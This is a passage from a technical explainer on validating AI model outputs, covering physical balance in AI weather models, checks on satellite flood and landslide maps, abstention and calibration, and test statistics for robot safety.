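A positive number means the forecast is less balanced than ERA5, and a negative number means it is more balanced. The target is zero because real winds depart from geostrophic balance around fronts, storms and the jet stream, and a forecast in perfect balance would lack some real weather.

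FuXi's wind almost completely stops matching its pressure field. By day ten, its geostrophic mismatch is over 100 kilometres per hour larger than ERA5's. Noise would have this effect, because the formula uses the slope of the pressure level, and small bumps between grid points make the slope steep. FuXi also has the most negative hydrostatic score of the models, so averaging the two checks could cancel the errors and hide both faults.

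Kasteleyn and colleagues interpret the negative hydrostatic scores as a sign of smoothing, which removes natural atmospheric irregularities. But the effect is small, since GraphCast's score of −19.45 corresponds to a temperature difference of about 0.13 degrees. They also note that ERA5's own hydrostatic imbalance comes mainly from data processing, such as interpolation between levels, and not from storms. A model could therefore score below zero simply because it doesn't reproduce ERA5's processing errors.

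### When smoothing looks like balance

Departures from geostrophic balance are concentrated at small scales, so blurring any weather map makes it look more balanced. A fair comparison needs a reference that is equally blurred. In October 2026, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, made such a comparison for GraphCast and two other older models, Aurora and ArchesWeather. They used 48 forecasts from 2020 and two ratios:

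r_geo = average of |u_ageo| / average of |u_geo|

r_div = average of |δ| / average of |ζ|

In the first ratio, u_geo is the wind that balance requires and u_ageo is the rest of the wind. In the second, δ is the divergence, which measures how much air flows out of a point horizontally, and ζ is the vorticity, which measures how much the air rotates around the point. Lower ratios mean a better-balanced flow.

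At most heights, GraphCast and Aurora were slightly more balanced than ERA5. ArchesWeather, which has a much coarser grid, was far more balanced, with ratios about 0.1 lower. When Beylich and colleagues reduced ERA5's energy at each wavelength to match each model's, most of the differences disappeared. This suggests that at the scales these models represent, wind and pressure are about as consistent with each other as in ERA5.

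This answers the criticism that the models are too balanced, but the detail is still missing. It also applies only to the first forecast step, which is 6 hours for GraphCast and Aurora and 24 for ArchesWeather. It is compatible with the results of Kasteleyn and colleagues, who also found GraphCast slightly more balanced than ERA5 after 12 hours, with the mismatch of 2 metres per second developing later. The October study also doesn't test hydrostatic balance, where the negative scores are largest.

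Engineers should report the effective resolution next to every balance score, because a low imbalance is much less impressive at a resolution of 1,000 kilometres than at 100 kilometres.

### Newer and generative models

Many recent systems are generative. They produce a set of possible forecasts instead of one average, so their forecasts should be less blurred. In March 2026, Garg and colleagues compared ten models, running each from 30 start dates for up to 15 days. Three of the models generate such sets: Atlas, which uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators; FourCastNet 3; and AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's ensemble model.

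Blurring is a much smaller problem for AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and Atlas. On day five, the energy in AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 forecasts stayed close to ERA5's across scales, with scores above 0.94 out of 1. Atlas kept more fine detail than most models trained on squared error.

Garg and colleagues measure balance by averaging four checks into a score from 0 to 1: geostrophic balance, hydrostatic balance, low divergence compared with vorticity, and thermal wind balance, which links the change of wind with height to horizontal temperature differences. ERA5 scores only about 0.55, so a higher score isn't necessarily better.

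Atlas's score fell to about 0.40 by day 15. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the way Atlas generates each field. The wind and pressure fields each have a realistic amount of energy, but their patterns match each other less and less. AIFS-ENS had a more specific fault, scoring only about 0.11 on the divergence check on day five. It scored about 0.9 on the hydrostatic check, like every other model, so its average score makes the fault look milder. Garg and colleagues suspect that the random noise that varies its forecasts also creates spurious inflows and outflows. No experiment yet supports either explanation.

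Pangu-Weather stayed at about 0.63 throughout. If 0.55 is the realistic value, Pangu-Weather is too balanced, though some of the gap probably comes from its smoother fields.

Generative models can also produce noise. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of global AI models during the South Asian monsoon, found a buildup of energy near the grid scale in most of them, including GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind.

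One of the newest systems is WeatherNext 3, which Google runs operationally. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report in *WeatherNext 3* that it makes 64 forecasts at a time, each 15 days long, and sets a new record for the skill of probabilistic forecasts in this range. The training score is computed separately for each variable at each location and time, so it doesn't directly reward winds that are consistent with the pressure. The model may still learn this relationship from its data, but a good score can't confirm that it has.

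Some budgets are hard to check. Nobody can work out from WeatherNext 3's output alone whether water is conserved, because the model predicts three versions of rainfall, based on different data sources, and doesn't predict evaporation.

### Accuracy and physical behaviour

Garg and colleagues found that AIFS, FengWu and FuXi had the lowest errors for the height of the 500 hPa level at most forecast lengths, but FengWu and FuXi were by far the worst at conserving kinetic energy. On a scale where 1 means no change over the forecast and 0 means the energy has halved or doubled, they scored about 0.01 and 0.02. Most models trained on squared error scored above 0.84. Root-mean-square error depends mainly on the large pressure systems, so a model can get these right while the rest of its wind field decays.

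A forecast's accuracy and its physical soundness are also nearly unrelated from day to day. Kasteleyn and colleagues compared the RMSE of Pangu-Weather's daily forecasts with eight of the physical measures. RMSE never explained more than 21% of the variation in a measure, and usually explained less than 5%. This test covers a single model, so it doesn't show whether more accurate models are also more physically sound.

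Making a model more physically realistic can make it less accurate. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested how models respond to tiny changes in the starting state. According to theory, errors too small to measure grow extremely fast at small scales in the real atmosphere, then spread to larger ones. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. Conventional models reproduce it, but in the AI models tiny errors grew slowly, at a rate that didn't depend on their size.

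Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to predict past weather from present weather, which should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing erase small differences as time moves forward, so a conventional simulation run backwards amplifies them until it blows up. The backward AI model nevertheless remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward version.

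They trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out small scales and fast changes. The four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which take steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, can be used to test this. With 24-hour steps, forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days and tiny errors grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as in a conventional model, but forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. However, 1-hour steps also require 24 times as many predictions, each of which adds error, so this test alone doesn't isolate the cause. In experiments with a simplified model of the atmosphere, AI models trained on complete data behaved more physically and had errors about seven times as large, which supports the explanation.

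With larger initial errors, the AI and conventional models behaved alike, so the missing butterfly effect may do little harm in a five-day forecast. But it would mislead a scientist who used the AI model to estimate how much near-perfect measurements could improve forecasts.

### Correct physics for the wrong experiment

A physically sound output can still be useless. If a program submitted last year's ERA5 data as next week's forecast, the wind would be consistent with the pressure and the energy would be distributed correctly across scales, but the data wouldn't predict next week's weather. Simulations have the same problem when their settings differ from those the user requested.

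*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes such a case from November 2026. A language model writes the input files for GEOS, a conventional simulator of underground flow, and GEOS then calculates what happens to carbon dioxide stored in rock. One request was to inject 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor the site until day 3,650. The generated files set the rate to 10 or 5 kilograms per second and never stopped the injection.

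The mass check compares the increase in stored carbon dioxide with the amount injected in the simulation. Here are both sides of that check, assuming that the faulty runs injected until day 3,650:

| Run | Injected | Increase in storage | Residual | Amount requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As requested | 252 million kg | 252 million kg | 0 | 252 million kg |
| 5 kg/s without a stop | 1,577 million kg | 1,577 million kg | 0 | 252 million kg |
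| 10 kg/s without a stop | 3,154 million kg | 3,154 million kg | 0 | 252 million kg |

All three runs pass because the simulator conserved mass in each. The check doesn't use the last column. An operator who relied on the third run would see the simulated pressure and spread for more than 12 times the planned amount of gas.

Taverniers and colleagues now also compare each run with the request. Before the simulation, a program checks that the input file contains the requested rate and injection period. Afterwards, the stored mass at the end of injection must be within 1% of 252,288,000 kilograms and must then stay constant to within 1% of that amount. They also replaced the language model with ordinary code for writing the schedule. Five new runs passed every check.

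Physics checks miss other errors in similar ways. Taverniers and colleagues put seven faults, one at a time, into a valid input file and switched off the checks that normally run before a simulation. Four faults stopped the simulator and one failed the physics checks, but two passed. One was a negative rock density, which the density check missed because it covers only the fluid's density. The other made the layer that should seal the gas in as permeable as the storage rock beneath it. Such a layer is physically possible, so it breaks no physical law, but it doesn't match the site the user described.

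Comparing every setting with a written request is laborious, so Taverniers and colleagues tried using a second language model to do it. They gave it 12 valid input files and 12 that each contradicted the request in a way the existing checks didn't cover. It found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the valid files and sent the other 11 to a person for review. The researchers had decided in advance that it must approve at least 11 of the valid files, so they left it out of their main evaluation.

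## Checking flood, fire and landslide maps made from satellite images

No physical law fixes how many pixels of a satellite image are under water, whereas the total mass of dry air in a weather forecast has to stay constant. Forecasters can also check a forecast by waiting to see what the weather does, but floodwater often drains away without anyone having recorded how far it reached.

Most reference maps are interpretations of images. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, point out that the water visible when a satellite passes over may not be the flood's greatest extent. They also describe a dataset of 25 California wildfires in which a rule about pixel colours produced the fire outlines. A model that matches those outlines has learned the rule and may still be wrong about the fire. Labelling by hand only partly solves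 this problem. *Accuracy and efficiency of compact foundation models for surface-water mapping during floods* (2026) notes that vegetation and cloud hide water from the people who draw the labels, and that a test on clear-sky images can't show how well a model maps a flood at its cloudy peak.

Engineers can still check several things:

- whether the terrain and the flow of water make the mapped hazard plausible
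- whether a second sensor, or a simulation of the flood, gives a similar map
- whether the image resembles those the model was trained on
- whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right

For the second check, *Evaluating the effects of preprocessing, method selection, and hyperparameter tuning* (2025) compares radar flood maps with hydrodynamic simulations, which calculate where the water would go. The confidence check is rare. Of the 137 hazard studies that Farajpoor and Narimani reviewed, 16 reported any method for measuring uncertainty and only two reported calibrated probabilities.

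### Terrain and water flow

Flood models often confuse shaded hillsides with water because both are dark. In *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) remove mapped flood pixels on slopes steeper than 15 degrees that the sun barely reaches. They also remove permanent water and pixels with dense green vegetation or distortion from haze or smoke. These filters removed 2.6% of the mapped area across 19 floods, but 19% in a flood below the Italian Apennines. The vegetation filter can also delete real floods under green trees.

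Landslide maps need a different check, applied to whole patches. *GeoPhysAdapter* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 55 landslide events it had not trained on. About 70% of the falsely mapped area lay in connected patches that contained at most 10% real landslide. These patches were whole false detections, often on bare ground. Terrain data at 30-metre resolution are too coarse to correct a single 10-metre pixel, but they can show that an entire patch is in an implausible place.

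Liu and colleagues therefore predict what share of each patch is real, using its slope, its position relative to streams, the change between images and the model's confidence. They remove a patch if

p < J / (1 + J)

- p is the predicted share of the patch that is real landslide.
- J is the map's intersection over union (IoU) before the correction, which is the area that map and reference share divided by the area that either covers.

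The rule follows from the definition of IoU. Removing a patch with i real and f false pixels reduces the shared area by i pixels and the combined area by f, which raises the IoU exactly when i / f is less than J, the IoU before removal. Here J was 0.218, so real pixels must make up less than J / (1 + J) = 17.9% of the patch.

Removing whole patches cut the number of wrong pixels by 24%, while adjusting individual pixels cut it by 8%. The IoU rose by 0.031, of which about 0.019 depended on the terrain and water-flow data. But the rule would delete a patch of 100 pixels even if 15 of them were a real landslide. That improves the IoU, but a rescue team might accept the 85 wrong pixels to avoid missing the landslide.

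An implausible location is evidence against a landslide, but a steep, wet slope doesn't prove that one happened. Liu and colleagues tried using the same kind of evidence to add landslides the model had missed, and found it too weak. They leave a patch unchanged where the terrain data are invalid.

### When two references disagree

Kolluru and colleagues tested Prithvi-EO-2.0, a geo-foundation model from NASA and IBM, on 19 floods from 2017 to 2025. Developers had fine-tuned it on 446 labelled images from 11 other floods, and its IoU for water on that benchmark was 0.83. Its average IoU for water on the 19 floods was 0.46.

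That figure depends on the reference. The Copernicus Global Flood Monitoring product (GFM) uses radar and maps only floodwater. The American product DSWx uses optical images and maps all surface water, including rivers and lakes. Precision is the share of the mapped flood that the reference confirms, and recall is the share of the reference that the map includes:

| Flood | Precision, GFM | Recall, GFM | Precision, DSWx | Recall, DSWx |
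|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya 2023 | 84% | 93% | 73% | 97% |
| Brazil 2024 | 36% | 100% | 82% | 72% |
| Nigeria 2024 | 23% | 98% | 98% | 63% |
| Myanmar 2024 | 14% | 69% | 60% | 34% |

For Nigeria, most of the mapped flood appears false when checked against one reference, but nearly all of it appears real when checked against the other. Kolluru and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the references' different definitions of water. That can't be the whole explanation, because they had already used GFM's own mask to remove permanent water from the maps. They also observe that many of the disputed pixels are cropland and wetland, where the model may detect soaked ground that GFM doesn't classify as flooded.

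DSWx is the less independent of the two references because it is made from the same Landsat and Sentinel-2 images that Prithvi uses. A cloud that hides water in those images hides it from both.

#### A bad score from a good model

The first comparison with DSWx for the Brazilian flood gave a precision of 4.9% and a recall of 4.6%. After Kolluru and colleagues corrected the processing and the comparison, the same model reached a precision of 82% and a recall of 72% without retraining. In one place they attribute the first result to a mismatch between definitions of water, and in another to that mismatch together with misaligned maps and different dates.

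Even a perfect map can score poorly if the reference uses a different definition of what to map. Suppose a lake covers 95 square kilometres and a flood adds 5. A perfect map of all water has a precision of only 5% against a floodwater reference. A perfect map of the flood alone has a recall of 5% against an all-water reference, but its precision is 100% because every flooded pixel is also water. DSWx is an all-water reference, so the difference in definitions could explain the low recall in Brazil, but the low precision must have come largely from the misalignment or the dates.

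If engineers had accepted the first score, they might have retrained the model to fix an error in the comparison. Kolluru and colleagues list 23 such failure modes:

- Eight concern obtaining and preparing the images, and caused 42% of the interruptions.
- Six concern running the model and reassembling its output.
- Five concern the filters applied afterwards.
- Four concern the comparison with references. They caused 12% of the interruptions but took the most work to fix.

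The failures can also combine. For example, inconsistent codes for missing data interfered with the correction for shaded slopes. After each fix, Kolluru and colleagues reprocessed all earlier floods to make sure nothing else had broken.

#### Warnings that need no reference

Real floods tend to form large connected areas, so a map made of scattered specks is suspicious. Kolluru and colleagues count the separate patches per square kilometre of mapped flood. The Libyan map had 1.3 and the Myanmar map had 30. Every map with fewer than 5 had an F1 score (which is high only if precision and recall are both high) above 0.7, and none with more than 15 exceeded 0.5. These thresholds come from the same 19 floods, so they still need to be tested on new ones.

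The IoU measured against GFM also differed by land cover. It was 52% on cropland but 4% among trees and in built-up areas. Tree canopies hide the water, and at a resolution of 30 metres a pixel in a town mixes water, roofs and shadows. A flood map should therefore mark these areas as unknown, because emergency planners could assume that a town left blank on the map is dry.

Kolluru and colleagues recommend the model for river floods over open land, where they report F1 scores consistently above 0.7. However, two of their six river floods, in Poland and California, did not score above 0.7 against either reference. Of all 19 floods, seven scored above 0.7 against GFM, and ten did so against at least one reference.

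### Deciding when to abstain

A system can also withhold a map it is likely to get wrong and send the image to a person. *SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) combines three kinds of signal to make this decision.

The input signal measures how unusual the place is relative to the locations in the model's original training data. It compares features such as elevation, slope and forest cover, and estimates how many training images came from nearby.

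The embedding signal uses each image's embedding, a list of numbers that the model computes from the image. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues sort the embeddings of the training images into 64 clusters. They measure how far a new image's embedding is from the centre of the nearest cluster, relative to the average distance for training images in that cluster. A second score compares the nearest cluster with all the others.

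The task signal comes from several networks trained to draw the same map. Their predictions can all be uncertain, as when every network gives a pixel a 50% chance of being flooded, or they can be confident but conflict, as when half the networks give 0% and half give 100%. SHRUG-FM measures both kinds of uncertainty and averages them over the area where the networks predict the hazard. This doesn't work if all the networks confidently miss a flood, because there is no predicted area to average over.

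A decision tree combines the signals by applying at most three tests in a row, so an analyst can see why it rejected an image. In one tree for burn scars, the first test is whether the embedding is unfamiliar and the next is whether the networks disagree. The tree learns from labelled images which maps failed, meaning those with an F1 score below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides.

Coverage is the share of maps the system keeps, and risk is the share of those that fail:

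| Risk | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping every map | 33% | 21% | 53% |
| Keeping 75%, SHRUG-FM | 22.3% | 14.9% | 47.1% |
| Keeping 75%, best single signal | 20.3% | 13.9% | 47.1% |
| Keeping 50%, SHRUG-FM | 9.0% | 10.7% | 42.5% |
| Keeping 50%, best single signal | 13.7% | 10.8% | 41.2% |

Abstaining clearly helps with burn scars and floods. Landslide maps remain unreliable even after the system discards half of them, though that result comes from only 68 test images. Averaged over all coverage levels, the combination consistently beats single signals, as the paper states. At these two levels, its advantage is clear only for burn scars at 50% coverage.

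Leaving out the input signal improved the average for all three hazards. For burn scars and floods, a tree using only the two uncertainty scores also did better than the full system. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues suspect the geographic features add noise when there are few examples to learn from, but keep them because analysts can interpret them. The features may be more useful for choosing new training data. *SHRUG-FM*, a later conference abstract (Cohrs, Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues, 2026), reports that failures cluster in particular regions and climates.

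#### Ten tiles

In an invented example, the system checks ten flood tiles. It keeps a tile if the networks' disagreement is at most 0.10 and the tile's distance from the nearest cluster is at most 2, where 1 is the average distance for training images. The F1 scores become known only later, and a score below 0.6 counts as a failure.

| Tile | Disagreement | Distance | Decision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
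| A | 0.01 | 0.8 | keep | 0.91 |
| B | 0.02 | 1.0 | keep | 0.85 |
| C | 0.02 | 2.4 | abstain | 0.41 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.9 | keep | 0.78 |
| E | 0.04 | 1.1 | keep | 0.35 |
| F | 0.05 | 1.2 | keep | 0.72 |
| G | 0.07 | 1.0 | keep | 0.66 |
| H | 0.11 | 1.3 | abstain | 0.70 |
| I | 0.14 | 1.9 | abstain | 0.52 |
| J | 0.19 | 1.6 | abstain | 0.30 |

Without abstention, four of the ten maps fail, so the risk is 40%. The rule keeps six tiles, of which only E fails, so coverage is 60% and risk is 17%. With the disagreement limit alone, the system would also keep C, and two of seven maps would fail.

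The rule rejects H even though its map was good, so an analyst reviews it unnecessarily. E is the more serious problem because the rule accepts a wrong map when the image is familiar and the networks agree. Lowering the disagreement limit to 0.03 would exclude E, but also F and G, leaving only three tiles. Conformal prediction can set limits that bound the error rate for tiles like those in the calibration set.

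An alternative is to flag individual pixels. *Accuracy and efficiency of compact foundation models* found that many errors were concentrated in a small share of pixels with high uncertainty, so a person could inspect those instead of the whole map.

### Confidence under cloud, noise and blur

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, taken over groups of predictions with different levels of confidence. If a model is 90% confident about a group of images and right about 60% of them, the gap for that group is 0.3. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful map. If 1% of an area is flooded, a model that gives every pixel a 1% chance of flooding has a calibration error of zero but doesn't identify any flooded pixels.

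Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, August 2026) tested the calibration of 16 encoders, the parts of models that turn images into embeddings. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs; the last was an untrained baseline. They kept the encoders' weights fixed and trained a small network on top of each. They used four datasets for classifying whole images and five for labelling pixels, none of them hazard maps. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity, using cloud only in the classification tests.

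In classification, average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covers the whole image. Some loss is unavoidable because cloud hides the land, but a well-calibrated model would become less confident as its accuracy fell. Nearly all the encoders became overconfident instead. On clean images, the average calibration error was below 0.04 for both groups of trained encoders. At the third level of cloud, it was 0.40 for those trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.24 for those trained on photographs. The encoders in the two groups also differ in size and design, so the training images may not be the cause of the gap.

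Cloud also changed how the 16 encoders ranked. Lehmann and colleagues compared the rankings on clean images with those at the third level of cloud, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship. The correlation was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.07 for calibration. A correlation of 0.07 means that about 64 of the 120 pairs of encoders kept their order, where chance would give 60. The calibration ranking on clean images is therefore almost useless for predicting which encoder will be best calibrated under cloud.

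Standard corrections helped little. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidence levels by one factor fitted on clean images, left the satellite group's error at 0.40. Combining five networks helped somewhat at the third level of cloud. A different type of classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Abstaining on the 10% of images with the lowest confidence improved accuracy less and less as the images got worse, and eventually not at all.

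These results are a reason for caution about SHRUG-FM, whose most useful signal is the networks' own uncertainty. They don't refute it, because SHRUG-FM was tested on real images with little cloud and used a different measure of uncertainty. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on embeddings instead, but have not tested whether this works better. Kolluru and colleagues use a simpler safeguard against cloud, with software that detects cloudy pixels and excludes them before the model runs.

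### What a model encodes and what it uses

A model can produce a correct map from the wrong evidence. For example, a fire-risk model might rely on how green a forest is rather than how dry it is, which would work until a green forest dried out. *PiCo* (She, Blake and colleagues, October 2026) presents a way to test which physical quantities a model's embeddings contain.

One study simulated 21,000 satellite images of forests while varying seven quantities, including total leaf area and the leaves' water, chlorophyll and dry matter. For each quantity, the study fitted a linear formula that predicts it from the model's embedding of the image. The formula defines a direction in the embedding space, and an image's position along that direction indicates how much of the quantity the embedding represents.

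In separate simulations of real forests, the positions for water and dry matter correlated with the true values at 0.67 to 0.82 for two models that use infrared light, Prithvi and OlmoEarth. When She and colleagues kept only visible light, the correlation for dry matter fell to about zero. They predicted that this would make it harder to distinguish dry vegetation from bare ground, and tests at Australian field sites supported this prediction. Without infrared, the models explained 19% to 21% less of the differences in dry vegetation and bare ground, compared with 6% to 11% less for green vegetation.

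The method can therefore reveal missing information before anyone trains a model for a specific task. It gives weaker evidence about how a model uses the information it has. Cleared land falls low on the leaf-area direction in both Prithvi and OlmoEarth, as it should. But when She and colleagues trained classifiers on the seven positions alone, leaf area mattered most for recognising cleared land with OlmoEarth, while chlorophyll mattered most with Prithvi. These results describe only the substitute classifiers, which kept between 70% and 94% of the accuracy of classifiers that used the full embeddings.

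The direction labelled "leaf area" can also be misleading, because it may partly measure brightness. Both models placed spruce lowest of the five conifers along this direction, although spruce forests usually have more leaf area than pine forests. In the simulations, more leaves generally meant more reflected infrared light. But real spruce crowns are so dense that they shade themselves, and spruce reflected the least infrared of the five. An analyst who took the label literally would wrongly conclude that a dense spruce forest had few needles.

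## How many tests are enough

Suppose the hospital delivery robot completes 200 test runs without breaking the 2-metre rule. It may still break the rule in use, because 200 runs can easily miss a rare violation. Engineers can calculate how common violations could still be, but the reliability of that calculation depends on how well the tests represent the conditions the robot will meet in use.

### The limit after clean tests

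Let p be the probability that a run contains a violation. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which n clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the violation rate |
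|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

After 200 tests without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, a robot that makes 100 deliveries a day would break the rule once or twice each day.

The number of clean tests needed to show a rate below p is n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, engineers need 299,572 clean tests. At two minutes each, these would take almost 14 months of nonstop testing. Corsi and colleagues call such testing infeasible for systems that need "five nines", or 99.999% reliability.

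A single violation in the 200 runs raises the limit from 1.5% to 2.35%. To get back to 1.5%, the team would need about 320 runs in total, with no further violations. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying robot policies, uses the general version of the formula, which gives the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures in n runs equals the chosen error level.

Clean tests are also less informative when the violation is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a language model that passes all 520 tests. That result is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it distinguishes well between those rates. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps to decide between the lower rates.

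### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that each test is a separate random draw from the conditions of use, but few test sets meet this standard. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) states the assumption formally for robots, with testers drawing every environment independently from the distribution in which the robot will work.

Many test sets contain near-repeats. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 driving scenarios in which only 4 were logically distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that didn't affect how the vehicle should drive. If all 52 tests had been independent and none had failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 5.6%. With 4 independent tests, it is 53%. For the same reason, the 23,000 rollouts that Peng and colleagues ran on 1,000 scenarios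 are not 23,000 independent trials. Runs on hardware can also be less independent because they share a badly calibrated camera or a worn gripper.

Repeated attempts at the same task may not be independent. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents three attempts at each of 56 physics research tasks, accounts for this by resampling whole tasks. It draws 56 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all three attempts at each, and recalculates the pass rate. It repeats this 10,000 times and uses the spread of the pass rates to calculate the confidence interval. This doesn't work when there are no failures, because every resample then has a 100% pass rate. In that case, a cautious team can count each scenario as one test, however often the robot repeats it.

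*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that limits calculated for a fixed number of trials don't hold if testers decide when to stop by looking at the results. For example, a team that restarts its count after every violation will eventually record 200 clean runs in a row with almost any robot.

Using the test set to choose the best model causes a similar error. Suppose a team saves 20 versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and each breaks the rule in 2% of runs. Any one checkpoint has less than a 2% chance of completing 200 tests without a violation, but if the results are independent, there is a 30% chance that at least one of the 20 does. The team would release that checkpoint and wrongly conclude that its violation rate is below 1.5%.

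The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint using one set of tests and calculate the limit from a new set. Alternatively, the team can divide the 5% by the number of candidates, which raises the limit for 200 clean tests to 3%. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) combines the two by using fresh scenarios for the final decision and correcting the limits for the number of policies still under consideration.

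The hardest problem is that test conditions can differ from conditions in use. If all 200 runs took place by day and the robot does 10% of its work at night, the tests don't measure how often it fails at night. In the worst case it breaks the rule on every night run, and the upper limit on its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1.5% + 10%, or about 11%. Supervision can also differ between testing and use. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which concerns software agents that earn more autonomy through clean approvals, points out that those approvals put an upper limit on the failure rate under review, but the operator needs to know the rate without review.

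### Conformal prediction

The limits described so far apply to a system's overall violation rate. Conformal prediction, the family of methods SCP-NL2TL uses to set its translation thresholds, puts a limit on the error of individual outputs.

Suppose the hospital robot estimates its distance to people from camera images, and an overestimate could bring it too close. Engineers measure the true distance in 19 cases and record by how many centimetres each estimate was too high. In order, the errors are:

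0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 24, 41

They want a margin that is large enough 90% of the time. The rule, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out, is to take the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here n is 19 and the accepted error rate α is 0.1, so k is 18 and the margin is 24 centimetres. The robot subtracts this margin from every estimate before it applies the 2-metre rule.

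This works because, if the next case comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds the margin only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20. The guarantee holds even if the distance estimates are poor, though the margin will then be larger. But conformal prediction still needs many cases to guarantee a very low failure rate. Guaranteeing 90% with a finite margin takes at least nine cases, and guaranteeing 99.999% takes at least 99,999.

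The exact guarantee is that the margin suffices with at least 90% probability, averaged over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn and all the new cases the robot might meet. The 19 cases they drew may be unrepresentative, in which case the margin could suffice less often. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for this variation, which implies about an 8% chance that the margin suffices less than 80% of the time. With 1,000 cases, the margin typically suffices between 88% and 92% of the time.

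#### A subgroup that always fails

A margin can meet its target on average over new cases and still never be large enough for one group. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. A method that is always right for A and never for B is right 90% of the time overall. If group B is people in wheelchairs, and the camera model always places them half a metre too far away, the robot comes too close to every one of them while still meeting its 90% target.

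Engineers can calibrate each group separately, which guarantees 90% within each. But they have to know which groups matter, and each group needs its own calibration data. No method can guarantee 90% for every possible input without further assumptions.

#### Steps that depend on each other

A robot's decisions within one run depend on each other, so they can't serve as separate calibration cases. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) studied robots that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. At each step, conformal prediction produces a set of plausible moves, and the robot asks for help if the set is too large. With calibration on individual steps and a 90% target, one policy's sets contained the correct move only 85.4% of the time.

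They then used only the score of the worst step from each route. This guarantees that on at least 90% of routes, the correct move is in the set at every step, if new routes resemble the old ones. The average set for that policy grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7. In buildings that the policies had not trained in, only one of six combinations of policy and dataset still met the route-level target.

To prepare for such changes, *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) calibrated detectors of robot failures on ordinary runs and on runs with added clutter and reworded instructions. Detection improved in all four settings, two simulated and two real. The added runs make the calibration data more like the conditions of use, but they don't restore the guarantee.

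### Searching for failures

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At a distance of 50 metres, the typical error along the road was 2 metres. The truck never collided in 2,000 random runs.

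They then used two methods that search for the noise most likely to cause a crash:

- Adaptive stress testing trains a second program by reinforcement learning to choose the noise at each moment. The program earns more for likely noise and pays a penalty if the run ends without a collision, which is larger the further apart the vehicles stayed.
- Diffusion-based failure sampling starts with random noise sequences and keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together. It trains a generative model on those, draws new sequences from the model and repeats the process.

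| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

These figures exclude the 1,000 training runs that each method needed first. Adaptive stress testing found collisions in few runs, but it tends to repeat one pattern, and its noise was much less likely to occur than the diffusion method's. The diffusion method found nine collisions. Four were unavoidable because no truck could have braked hard enough, and the other five were planner failures, which engineers can fix.

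Warner and colleagues have not tested whether these failures also occur on a real truck. At the speed and price they report, 300,000 random simulated runs would cost only about $4,700. If none of those runs ended in a collision, the result would put an upper bound on the collision rate only in the simulator, for this scenario and this noise.

### From failures to a failure rate

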